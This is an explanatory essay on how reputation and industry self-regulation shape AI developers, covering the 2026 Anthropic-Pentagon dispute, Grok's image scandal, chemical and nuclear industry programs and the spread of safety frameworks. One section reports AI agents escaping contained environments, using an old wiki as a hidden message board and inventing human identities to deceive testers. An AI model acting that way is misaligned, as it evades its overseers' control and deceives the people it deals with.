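A dispute in early 2026 tested how all these audiences respond when a company refuses to do something on safety or ethical grounds. In July 2025, Anthropic had signed a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The department used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

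The department then insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, as Hendrix (2026) records in *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow two uses. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave the reasons:

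- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei accepted that they might one day be vital for defense, but thought current AI was too unreliable to control them.

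On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei had said this label was reserved for US adversaries and had never been applied to an American company. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

**Consumers** reacted within hours. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. On February 28, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% the next day. It reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier.

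These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on February 28, but a few days later they were only 2% below the previous week's level. Its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Downloading a second chatbot is free, and many people who tried Claude may have kept ChatGPT.

Anthropic did gain paying customers. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reported that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, based on card data from about 28 million US consumers. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) used data from the same company and reported a smaller increase of roughly 75% since January. The dispute can't explain all of this growth. The steepest rise began in late January, weeks before Amodei's refusal,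 and Anthropic had also released new products and run a popular marketing campaign.

**Business customers** had more reason to worry. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarizes the damage that Anthropic's executives described in court filings in March. They expected to immediately lose Defense Department revenue worth more than $150 million a year. One partner had switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, ending the prospect of more than $100 million in sales. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the dispute. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

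The executives were asking a court for help, so they had an incentive to emphasize the harm, and the largest figure was a forecast. Even so, the specific deals show how hard it would be for consumers to replace the lost revenue. Most of Claude's new subscribers chose a plan costing $20 a month, or $240 a year. At that price, Anthropic would need 625,000 subscribers to replace $150 million in annual revenue, and more than 8 million to replace $2 billion.

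Many of the business customers who left probably feared losing their own government work, and did not necessarily object to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons. Figma, a design software company, had for instance used Claude to build features for products it sold to federal agencies. In May it told investors that the designation might harm those sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

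**Staff** at rival companies supported Anthropic. Dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a legal brief in a personal capacity, warning that the designation set a dangerous precedent, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. This could help Anthropic recruit, but signing a brief is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs, and the brief doesn't show that anyone has moved to Anthropic.

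More than 200 **investors** had put over $60 billion into Anthropic, half of it in the month before the dispute came to a head. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) described all of it as in danger, and the company's chief financial officer warned that raising money would become more expensive. But investors do not seem to have abandoned Anthropic, since the press still described its planned IPO as highly anticipated in September.

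The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two cases. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

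That argument shows why the same reputation can both help and hurt a company. Anthropic's refusal gave everyone the same information about how it would behave. Many consumers trusted it more, but the Pentagon decided it couldn't rely on a supplier that might say no. There were more consumers, but the Pentagon could cancel a large contract and frighten other customers away.

After the backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed its agreement with the Pentagon and announced plans to amend it so that the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. This is fairly good evidence that public opinion can influence a developer, since the change followed the criticism so closely. It is weaker evidence that it can make one give up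 something valuable, because OpenAI gave up very little if the Pentagon had no plans to use its systems that way.

### Grok's sexualized images

A few weeks earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had come under attack for having too few restrictions rather than too many. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the victims were women, and some were children.

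The scandal was easy to understand and received attention around the world. Yet on January 6, with the story already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had probably agreed to provide most of the money before the scandal began, so the deal doesn't prove that they were indifferent to it. On January 12, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks.

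xAI's first major response, on January 9, was to limit Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but left the ability in place for those who paid. Governments then increased the pressure. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and on January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under a law that allows large fines. On January 14, California's attorney general announced an investigation too. X said the same day that Grok's account would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that the restriction would cover paying subscribers as well.

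The sequence of events suggests that the threat of official action influenced xAI more than the fear of losing customers, as the research on pollution would predict for harm to outsiders. Public anger still mattered because it gave officials a reason to act quickly, but it affected xAI mainly through governments that could block the product or fine the company.

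## Why rivals share a reputation and make rules together

Part of a company's reputation depends on firms it doesn't control. When contaminated spinach made the news in the United States, sales of salad products fell in general, even for companies with no contamination. In 2002 the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this shared reputation a "reputation commons". The analogy is to a common pasture, which herders can ruin because each profits from grazing another animal while all share the damage.

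According to *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008), firms share a reputation commons when one firm's actions change how outsiders judge another. Share prices suggest that outsiders often can't judge each firm separately, so a careless firm can damage its rivals too. The paper cites research in which one company's drug recall lowered the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had made them.

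Rivals can also be punished for each other's conduct. The US government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so it made every chemical producer help pay for the cleanup. Protesters who object to an industry's working conditions often target one famous company. They targeted Starbucks and Nike even though conditions at the two companies' suppliers were no worse than at their competitors', so a good record gave a coffee or shoe company little protection.

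### How distrust of a group lasts

The standard economic model of group reputation comes from Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). It assumes that outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they judge each member partly by what the others have done. Outsiders who saw the whole record would have no reason to consider the group. If they saw none of it, members would gain nothing by behaving well.

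Suppose an industry has 100 firms, 10 of them cheat, and outsiders catch half of the cheats. Of the 95 firms with clean records, 5 are cheating, so a customer who picks one of the 95 has about a 5% chance of picking a cheat. Now suppose 80 firms cheat and outsiders again catch half. Of the 60 firms with clean records, 40 are cheating, so the customer's chance of picking a cheat rises to about 67%. Customers now have much less reason to trust an honest firm, even though its own conduct hasn't changed.

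Tirole's main example was corruption. In the model, some people are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest, the opportunists, do whatever benefits them more. Opportunists keep their records clean when most people are honest, because employers then trust anyone with a clean record. When most people are corrupt, employers suspect everyone, so a clean record is not worth giving up the gains from cheating.

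A group can also get stuck with a bad reputation. In an earlier version of the paper (1993), Tirole described a society that is mostly honest until cheating becomes much more profitable for a single period. Those who cheat then have stained records and little reason to reform. Employers can't distinguish innocent newcomers from the people who cheated, so the newcomers face the same suspicion and soon cheat too. If the older generation leaves slowly enough, the corruption never ends. A brief crackdown doesn't reverse it, because people have to behave honestly for some time before employers trust them.

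The model is about people, but King, Lenox and Barnett, among other scholars, applied the idea to whole industries. If it holds for industries, a careful company that enters a distrusted one earns a smaller reward for its care than it would have a few years earlier.

### Why each firm spends too little

When firms share a reputation, a firm can have too little incentive to buy precautions that would benefit the industry as a whole. Suppose an incident at one firm would cost its industry $100 million, of which that firm would bear $40 million. A $6 million precaution would lower the chance of the incident by ten percentage points. On average, this would save the industry $10 million but the firm only $4 million, so the firm won't buy it.

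The other $6 million goes to the firm's rivals, which pay nothing. If the industry has ten identical firms and each faces this choice, a firm's expected gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is:

| | The other nine take the precaution | The other nine don't |
|---|---|---|
| The firm takes the precaution | +4 | −2 |
| The firm doesn't | +6 | 0 |

Every firm would be $4 million better off if they all took the precaution than if none did. But each firm is $2 million better off skipping it, whatever the others do. Free riding means benefiting from other firms' precautions without paying for any.

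The ten firms could agree to take the precaution together, but the agreement would last only if breaking it cost a firm more than $2 million. Competitors have trouble arranging such a penalty because antitrust law often prevents them from punishing each other. However, a firm that would bear more than $60 million of the damage would buy the precaution alone. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) gives the chemical company DuPont as an example of a firm with so much at stake in its industry's reputation that it gains from acting even if others free ride.

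### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Anderson had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but competitors agreed. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled realizing that a company could have the best safety record in the world and still suffer from somebody else's accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even those that posed no danger to the public.

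Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavorable one rose from 40% to 58%. In the industry's own polls, people didn't distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care, a program that every member had to join. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to neighbors. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising.

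The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

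### What the program achieved

Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation. They studied 92 accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and measured how the share prices of other firms with chemical businesses changed over the next five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1%, and after the program began it was negligible.

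The time since Bhopal didn't explain the drop, which suggests that people weren't simply forgetting the disaster. The drop also appeared when the accident happened at a member of the program. Barnett and King think that members' openness reassured people. They quote a city manager who had toured a local Exxon plant and said, "I don't harbor the fears that I had."

Companies outside the program gained as much from this protection as its members did. They were free riding, since they didn't pay for tours or follow codes.

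Investors' calm doesn't show that the plants had become cleaner. King and Lenox tested whether they had, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as the theory of shared reputation would predict. They also tended to pollute more than similar companies. Economists call this adverse selection. A program that admits everyone is most attractive to firms with poor records, because membership makes them look like the rest. King and Lenox described the result as a "smoke screen" that keeps outsiders from telling good firms from bad ones.

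Members then improved more slowly than non-members. A likely explanation is moral hazard, where protection from a risk makes people less careful about it. A firm could benefit from the program's reputation whether or not it did the work the program called for. Toxic emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during the period, so a member could have pointed to real progress, but the program doesn't appear to have caused it.

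Firms chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help, and they would have improved slowly anyway. When King and Lenox looked at changes within the same firm, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this method had few changes in membership to measure.

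Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 1,523 firms and their 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They needed something that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might push Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. This method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

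Without the correction, membership seemed to go with much higher pollution per worker. The correction shrank that estimate by about four fifths, so King and Lenox's critics were right that much of the gap came from the kind of firm that joined. But the program still didn't seem to help. The corrected estimate ranged from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase, and in some versions of the analysis members polluted 7–9% more than equivalent non-members.

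The same program, without inspections, seems to have prevented some accidents while doing nothing for pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

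The difference fits the earlier point that reputation does more to prevent visible failures than hidden ones. An explosion is on the news that evening and frightens investors in every chemical company, while toxic emissions appear as numbers in a government database. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also suggested that managers may have prioritized the safety codes because those were closest to what had gone wrong at Bhopal.

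King and Lenox traced the weakness to the industry's aim of protecting its reputation. Fishermen who agree to catch fewer fish have to actually protect the fish, because they will go hungry if the fish disappear. A chemical company loses little from its own pollution unless the public gets angry, so its trade association can help it by reducing either the pollution or the anger, and changing people's opinions is often cheaper.

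After the criticism, the industry replaced the program's leaders, brought in outside auditors and created a way to discipline members, according to the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. King wrote there that later research suggested these changes had helped. But in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents after outside certification became mandatory in 2005. An auditor who confirms that a company has the right procedures may not learn much about whether its plant is safe.

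Lawsuits may have a stronger effect on rivals. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, found that after a high-profile environmental lawsuit against one company, others in its industry released fewer chemicals than comparable firms elsewhere. Their financial performance also declined, especially at the companies that had cut the most, probably because reducing pollution cost money. Firms seem to have paid for real changes when they thought they might be sued next.

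### The nuclear industry's inspectors

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its founding chairman said that each company with a reactor license was "a hostage of each other licensee".

INPO sends teams to inspect members' plants and grade them. It usually keeps the grades from the public, but it can tell the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a company that won't fix its problems. King and Lenox reported that it had done so twice by the time they wrote. The commission made its own inspections and ordered one plant to shut down.

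A nuclear company that ignored INPO could lose the income from a reactor, while a member of Responsible Care that ignored the codes risked some embarrassment at a meeting. In the example of the ten firms, the threat of such a loss would easily outweigh the $2 million a firm saves by breaking the agreement. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

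INPO also had an easier job than the chemical association. It had fewer companies to watch, and because the government regulated electricity, they competed less with each other. A nuclear company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose its customers to a cheaper one. It is hard to say how much of INPO's success came from its inspections and how much from these advantages. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says industry programs need four things to work as promised: credible penalties, open information, outside checks, and audiences that know enough to tell a good program from a bad one.

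### Do AI companies share a reputation?

On some issues, outsiders easily tell AI companies apart. Consumers angry about the Pentagon contract deleted ChatGPT and downloaded Claude. When Grok produced sexualized images of real people, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it but not other chatbots.

It is much harder to know which company is best at keeping an experimental model under control. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that three major incidents had made this a public question by September 2026. In each, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and did things nobody had authorized. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks together. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did. In another case, agents invented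 human identities to deceive people during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI also had a security incident in 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated the incident, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, joined OpenAI in mid-September in endorsing a possible pause in AI development, though they could have presented the hacking incidents as OpenAI's failure alone. This looks like the chemical industry's response to Bhopal, when competitors decided that an accident anywhere would hurt all of them. But the AI companies had other reasons to act together. They may have learned from the incidents that their own models could do the same thing, and Olson notes that impressive new abilities also prompted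 the statements. Stock markets dipped the next Monday because investors worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy, so the fall doesn't measure damage to the industry's reputation.

The reaction to the companies' proposal is better evidence of a shared reputation. Critics quickly attacked it, and they were suspicious of every leading developer, including Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Anthropic's chief executive was sincere but added that the new rules "would be good for his business". David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, had repeatedly dismissed such proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition. People found it confusing that Anthropic warned of a danger to all humanity while preparing to raise $100 billion from investors.

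Many of these critics had their own interests at stake. Some businesses use cheap models that anyone can download. Most of the best of these models come from Chinese companies, and the businesses feared that new rules would take them away. So Olson's account shows that influential people distrusted the leading developers as a group, but it is weaker evidence about the general public. The clearest evidence on the public comes from the experiments described earlier, in which one algorithm's mistake lowered people's expectations of a different one.

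### Rules among AI rivals

AI companies had an industry association well before these incidents. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research, publishes reports on good practice and passes information between companies and governments. Its founders and several charitable donors created a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and dangerous new abilities.

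Sharing this kind of information is easier than agreeing to spend money on safety. A company that hears about a new way to trick its model benefits from fixing the problem, even if nobody checks that it does. A month-long delay for testing is more like the precaution in the example, since the company that waits bears the whole burden and its rivals get part of the benefit. The forum has no inspectors like INPO's to enforce promises of that kind, and no regulator behind it that could shut a member down.

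The AI industry shares INPO's advantage of size. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and each would suffer badly if the public turned against AI, so any one of them might lose enough to justify paying for some precautions alone. But they compete much harder than electricity companies did. An AI developer might take a rival's customers by releasing a model a month early, whereas a nuclear company couldn't take a neighbor's customers by skipping an inspection.

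In September 2026, a day before the Joint Commitment, three of the forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were reported to be planning something stronger. They had first wanted the federal government to oversee them but now intended to create their own body, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and an expelled firm generally can't go on selling securities to the public. It has this power because the law requires brokers to belong and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A body that AI companies could leave whenever they liked would be closer to the early version of Responsible Care.

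One set of rules may also suit some developers much better than others. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, studied when two groups of producers with different costs can gain a common reputation by accepting a common regulator. They began with small cooperative banks in nineteenth-century Germany. A mostly urban group complained that failures at rural banks would damage its reputation, and it campaigned for a law requiring audits of every cooperative. Germany passed one in 1889, and the two groups kept complaining about each other's low standards.

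In Evans and Guinnane's model, customers know which group a producer belongs to but can't see quality before they buy. A common regulator would like to claim that both groups meet the same standard while quietly allowing a lower one where quality is expensive. Customers foresee this, so they believe in a common standard only if the two groups' costs are fairly similar and the cost of serving each extra customer falls as sales grow. Where those conditions don't hold and the groups don't already share a reputation, Evans and Guinnane conclude that compulsory licensing probably exists to keep competitors out.

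Software meets the condition about sales, since an AI company spends heavily on building a model and much less on each additional user. The condition about similar costs is more doubtful. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor users and withdraw a dangerous feature, but one that lets people download its model can do neither. The same safety standard might therefore cost the second company far more or be impossible for it to meet. This partly supports critics who suspect that the leading developers want rules their cheaper rivals can't follow. The rules could still be necessary, though, because a model that is expensive to make safe may also be more dangerous.

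Any new body would also need inspectors everyone trusted. Anthropic has suggested METR, but skeptics say the two organizations have too many financial and personal ties for Anthropic's competitors to accept it. Many other safety groups employ former OpenAI or Anthropic staff, or use the companies' models for free. Technology companies' earlier attempts to police themselves don't inspire much confidence either. Olson calls the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its decisions "largely toothless". Some people with Washington connections told Axios they were thinking of starting their own evaluation companies.

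## How a norm spreads among AI developers

AI companies can end up with similar rules without a joint standards body. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, and by the end of 2025 twelve developers had one. Concern for reputation could explain this, because a company without a framework looks more careless as its rivals adopt them. But companies also copy each other for reasons that have little to do with reputation.

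### Three pressures to conform

In *The iron cage revisited*, which first appeared in 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. Competition would have this effect if the best methods drove out the rest, but DiMaggio and Powell thought that organizations often became more similar without working any better. They described three other pressures:

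- **Coercion** comes from organizations that a firm depends on, such as a government or a large customer. It doesn't need a law behind it, because a firm may agree to a request to avoid losing money or support.
- **Imitation** is common when managers don't know what works. They copy a competitor that looks successful or respectable.
- **Professional standards** spread through people who share the same training and carry their habits from one employer to the next.

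*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how DiMaggio and Powell saw pressure to conform at WNET, a public television station in New York. WNET relied on government money, and after the Reagan administration cut its funding, it didn't want to upset its critics in Washington. It had many small, independent departments, but consultants advised it to centralize power, and it came to resemble other broadcasters.

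The clearest source of coercion in AI is a request from a government that could withhold contracts or pass stricter laws. Dependence on another company can have a similar effect. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, relies on American chips, and in 2024 it accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft after close consultation with the US government. These ties gave it good reason to publish a safety framework that Americans would recognize.

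Other companies can easily imitate the leading developers' documents. Nobody has long experience testing AI models for catastrophic dangers, and a company that invents its own policy may get it wrong in public. Managers who follow Anthropic or OpenAI can at least say they did what the leaders did.

Researchers can carry standards with them when they change jobs, though it is hard to show which ideas went with them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding the group that became METR, which introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned over the company's priorities and joined Anthropic. Both companies already had such policies by then, so Leike's move can't explain why either adopted one.

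DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* offers eleven hypotheses but does not test them, according to AcaWiki's summary. One is that organizations become more alike the more they deal with the state. The three pressures are hard to separate in practice. A company might publish a framework because a government asked for one, model it on a rival's and hire that rival's former staff to write it.

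### A tipping point among ten firms

A company may also wait to see how many others act first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a simple model of such decisions, with riots as the main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds vary because people have different things to gain and lose.

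The same model can describe ten AI firms deciding whether to publish a safety framework. Suppose one firm has a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 9. The firm with a threshold of 0 publishes regardless of what the others do. That is enough for the firm with a threshold of 1 to publish, and those two are enough for the firm with a threshold of 2. Eventually all ten publish.

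If the firm with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, and the other nine firms were unchanged, the first firm would still publish but no other firm would follow, so the norm would not spread. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

| | Thresholds | Firms with a framework after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Original industry | 0, 1, 2, 3, … 9 | 1, 2, 3, … 10 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 | 1, 1, 1, … |
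| The same, but a government persuades one of the firms with a threshold of 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, … 9 | 2, 3, 4, … 10 |

The last row extends Granovetter's example. One successful request from a government restarts the spread, and the remaining firms then join without persuasion.

Granovetter expressed the process in one equation. If r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than r, then

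**r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].**

The norm stops spreading when F(r) = r, because every firm that would join at that level already has. In the altered industry this happens at 10%, when one firm has published and no other firm has a threshold that low.

Granovetter warned against judging people's motives from what a group does. An observer might call the original industry responsible and the altered one reckless, although nine of their ten firms are identical. For the same reason, every company in an industry may have a safety framework even though only one would have written one if the others had not.

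Reputation is one reason a firm's decision might depend on how many others have adopted a norm. When nobody has a safety framework, a firm without one looks normal, but when nine out of ten have one, customers and journalists may ask why the last firm doesn't. The first firm to act also takes the biggest risk, since it accepts limits that its competitors may never adopt. Granovetter's simple threshold model leaves out the important possibility that a firm can join and later withdraw.

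### Facial recognition in June 2020

On May 25, 2020, a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. On June 8, IBM told members of Congress that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. The World Economic Forum's *IBM will no longer offer facial recognition technology* (2020) places this decision in the context of the protests. Amazon and Microsoft announced their own limits over the next three days.

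| Company | Promise | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 8 | Stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, with no end date | Signed a contract with the UK government in 2023 for a system that includes face matching |
| Amazon, June 10 | Stop police from using Rekognition, its facial recognition service, for one year | Extended the ban in 2021 until further notice |
| Microsoft, June 11 | Sell no facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governs it | Also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition in 2024 |

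IBM's promise sounded the most sweeping. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote that the company opposed any use of the technology, including other vendors' technology, for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). IBM also said it would end its research and development in the field (Peters, 2020, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*). But the words "general purpose" in its promise left room for exceptions. When critics objected to the British contract, worth about $70 million, IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and that nobody would use it for mass surveillance.

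Amazon's promise was shorter and narrower. It covered police use but let organizations that look for missing children and trafficking victims keep using Rekognition. Microsoft tied its promise to a law that Congress did not pass in the following years, so a temporary measure became open-ended.

The companies probably gave up little revenue by making these promises. Microsoft said it wasn't selling facial recognition to US police departments at the time, and reports suggested that IBM earned little from the technology. Amazon had more to lose, because some police forces already used Rekognition.

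The timing of the companies' decisions is good evidence that publicity mattered. Researchers had already found that IBM's software made errors on almost 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men, as Consumer Reports noted. A US government study had confirmed the problem, and civil rights groups had been campaigning against Amazon's sales to police since 2018. The companies had known about these criticisms for years but changed course only when millions of people were angry about policing.

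The timing is weaker evidence on whether the companies copied each other. All three faced the same protests, so they might have acted independently that week. But Amazon's sudden reversal two days after IBM's letter makes some copying likely. Lawmakers may have influenced the companies too. IBM addressed its letter to five Democrats in Congress, and several of them introduced a police reform bill the same day.

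The norm did not spread to every supplier. Clearview AI and the Japanese company NEC kept selling facial recognition to police, who could therefore still buy it after other suppliers stopped. A company whose main customers are police forces has little to gain by refusing to serve them, whereas Amazon and Microsoft sell to almost everyone and employ many people who sympathized with the protesters.

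### From one safety framework to twelve

Frontier safety frameworks spread more slowly, and governments played a more obvious part. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The British government was then preparing the first international summit on AI safety, and in October it published guidance on the safety processes it wanted developers to adopt.

| Date | What happened | Developers with a framework |
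|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI follows | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its own, and companies sign the Seoul commitments days later | 3 |
| End of 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a US start-up, have joined | 5 |
| End of 2025 | Seven more have joined, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | 12 |
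| September 2026 | No increase | 12 |

The Seoul commitments turned three companies' practice into something governments expected of many more. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that the drafters took inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories.

Signers promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. They also agreed to assess those risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. They agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

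Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the month of the deadline. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year. The number then stopped growing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, although companies kept revising theirs, and Anthropic alone had published nine versions.

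Outside advisers also helped spread the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collected excerpts from all twelve frameworks, which made it easy for a company to see how others had written theirs. METR also released an *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template with sample wording and blank sections that anyone may copy. The template drew mainly on a code of practice for the EU's AI law and partly on the companies' own documents. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, says in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that his nonprofit, which works on managing AI risks, helped write G42's framework. Like the consultants at WNET, these groups spread a few models of good practice from one organization to the next.

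### What companies copied

The frameworks share a basic design, but companies adopted some parts of it much more widely than others. METR counted how many of the twelve contained each element:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security to stop people from stealing the model | 11 |
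| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These counts cover only whether an element is present, so a weak version counts the same as a strong one. Every company kept a way to change its policy, but a third set no conditions for halting development. All twelve companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which covered halting both development and release, but only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for both.

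A halt could cost a developer months of sales, while a process for updating a document costs almost nothing. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible would copy the cheap parts first, which is roughly what happened. But eleven companies included protection against model theft even though it can be expensive, probably because a stolen model also hurts the company that built it.

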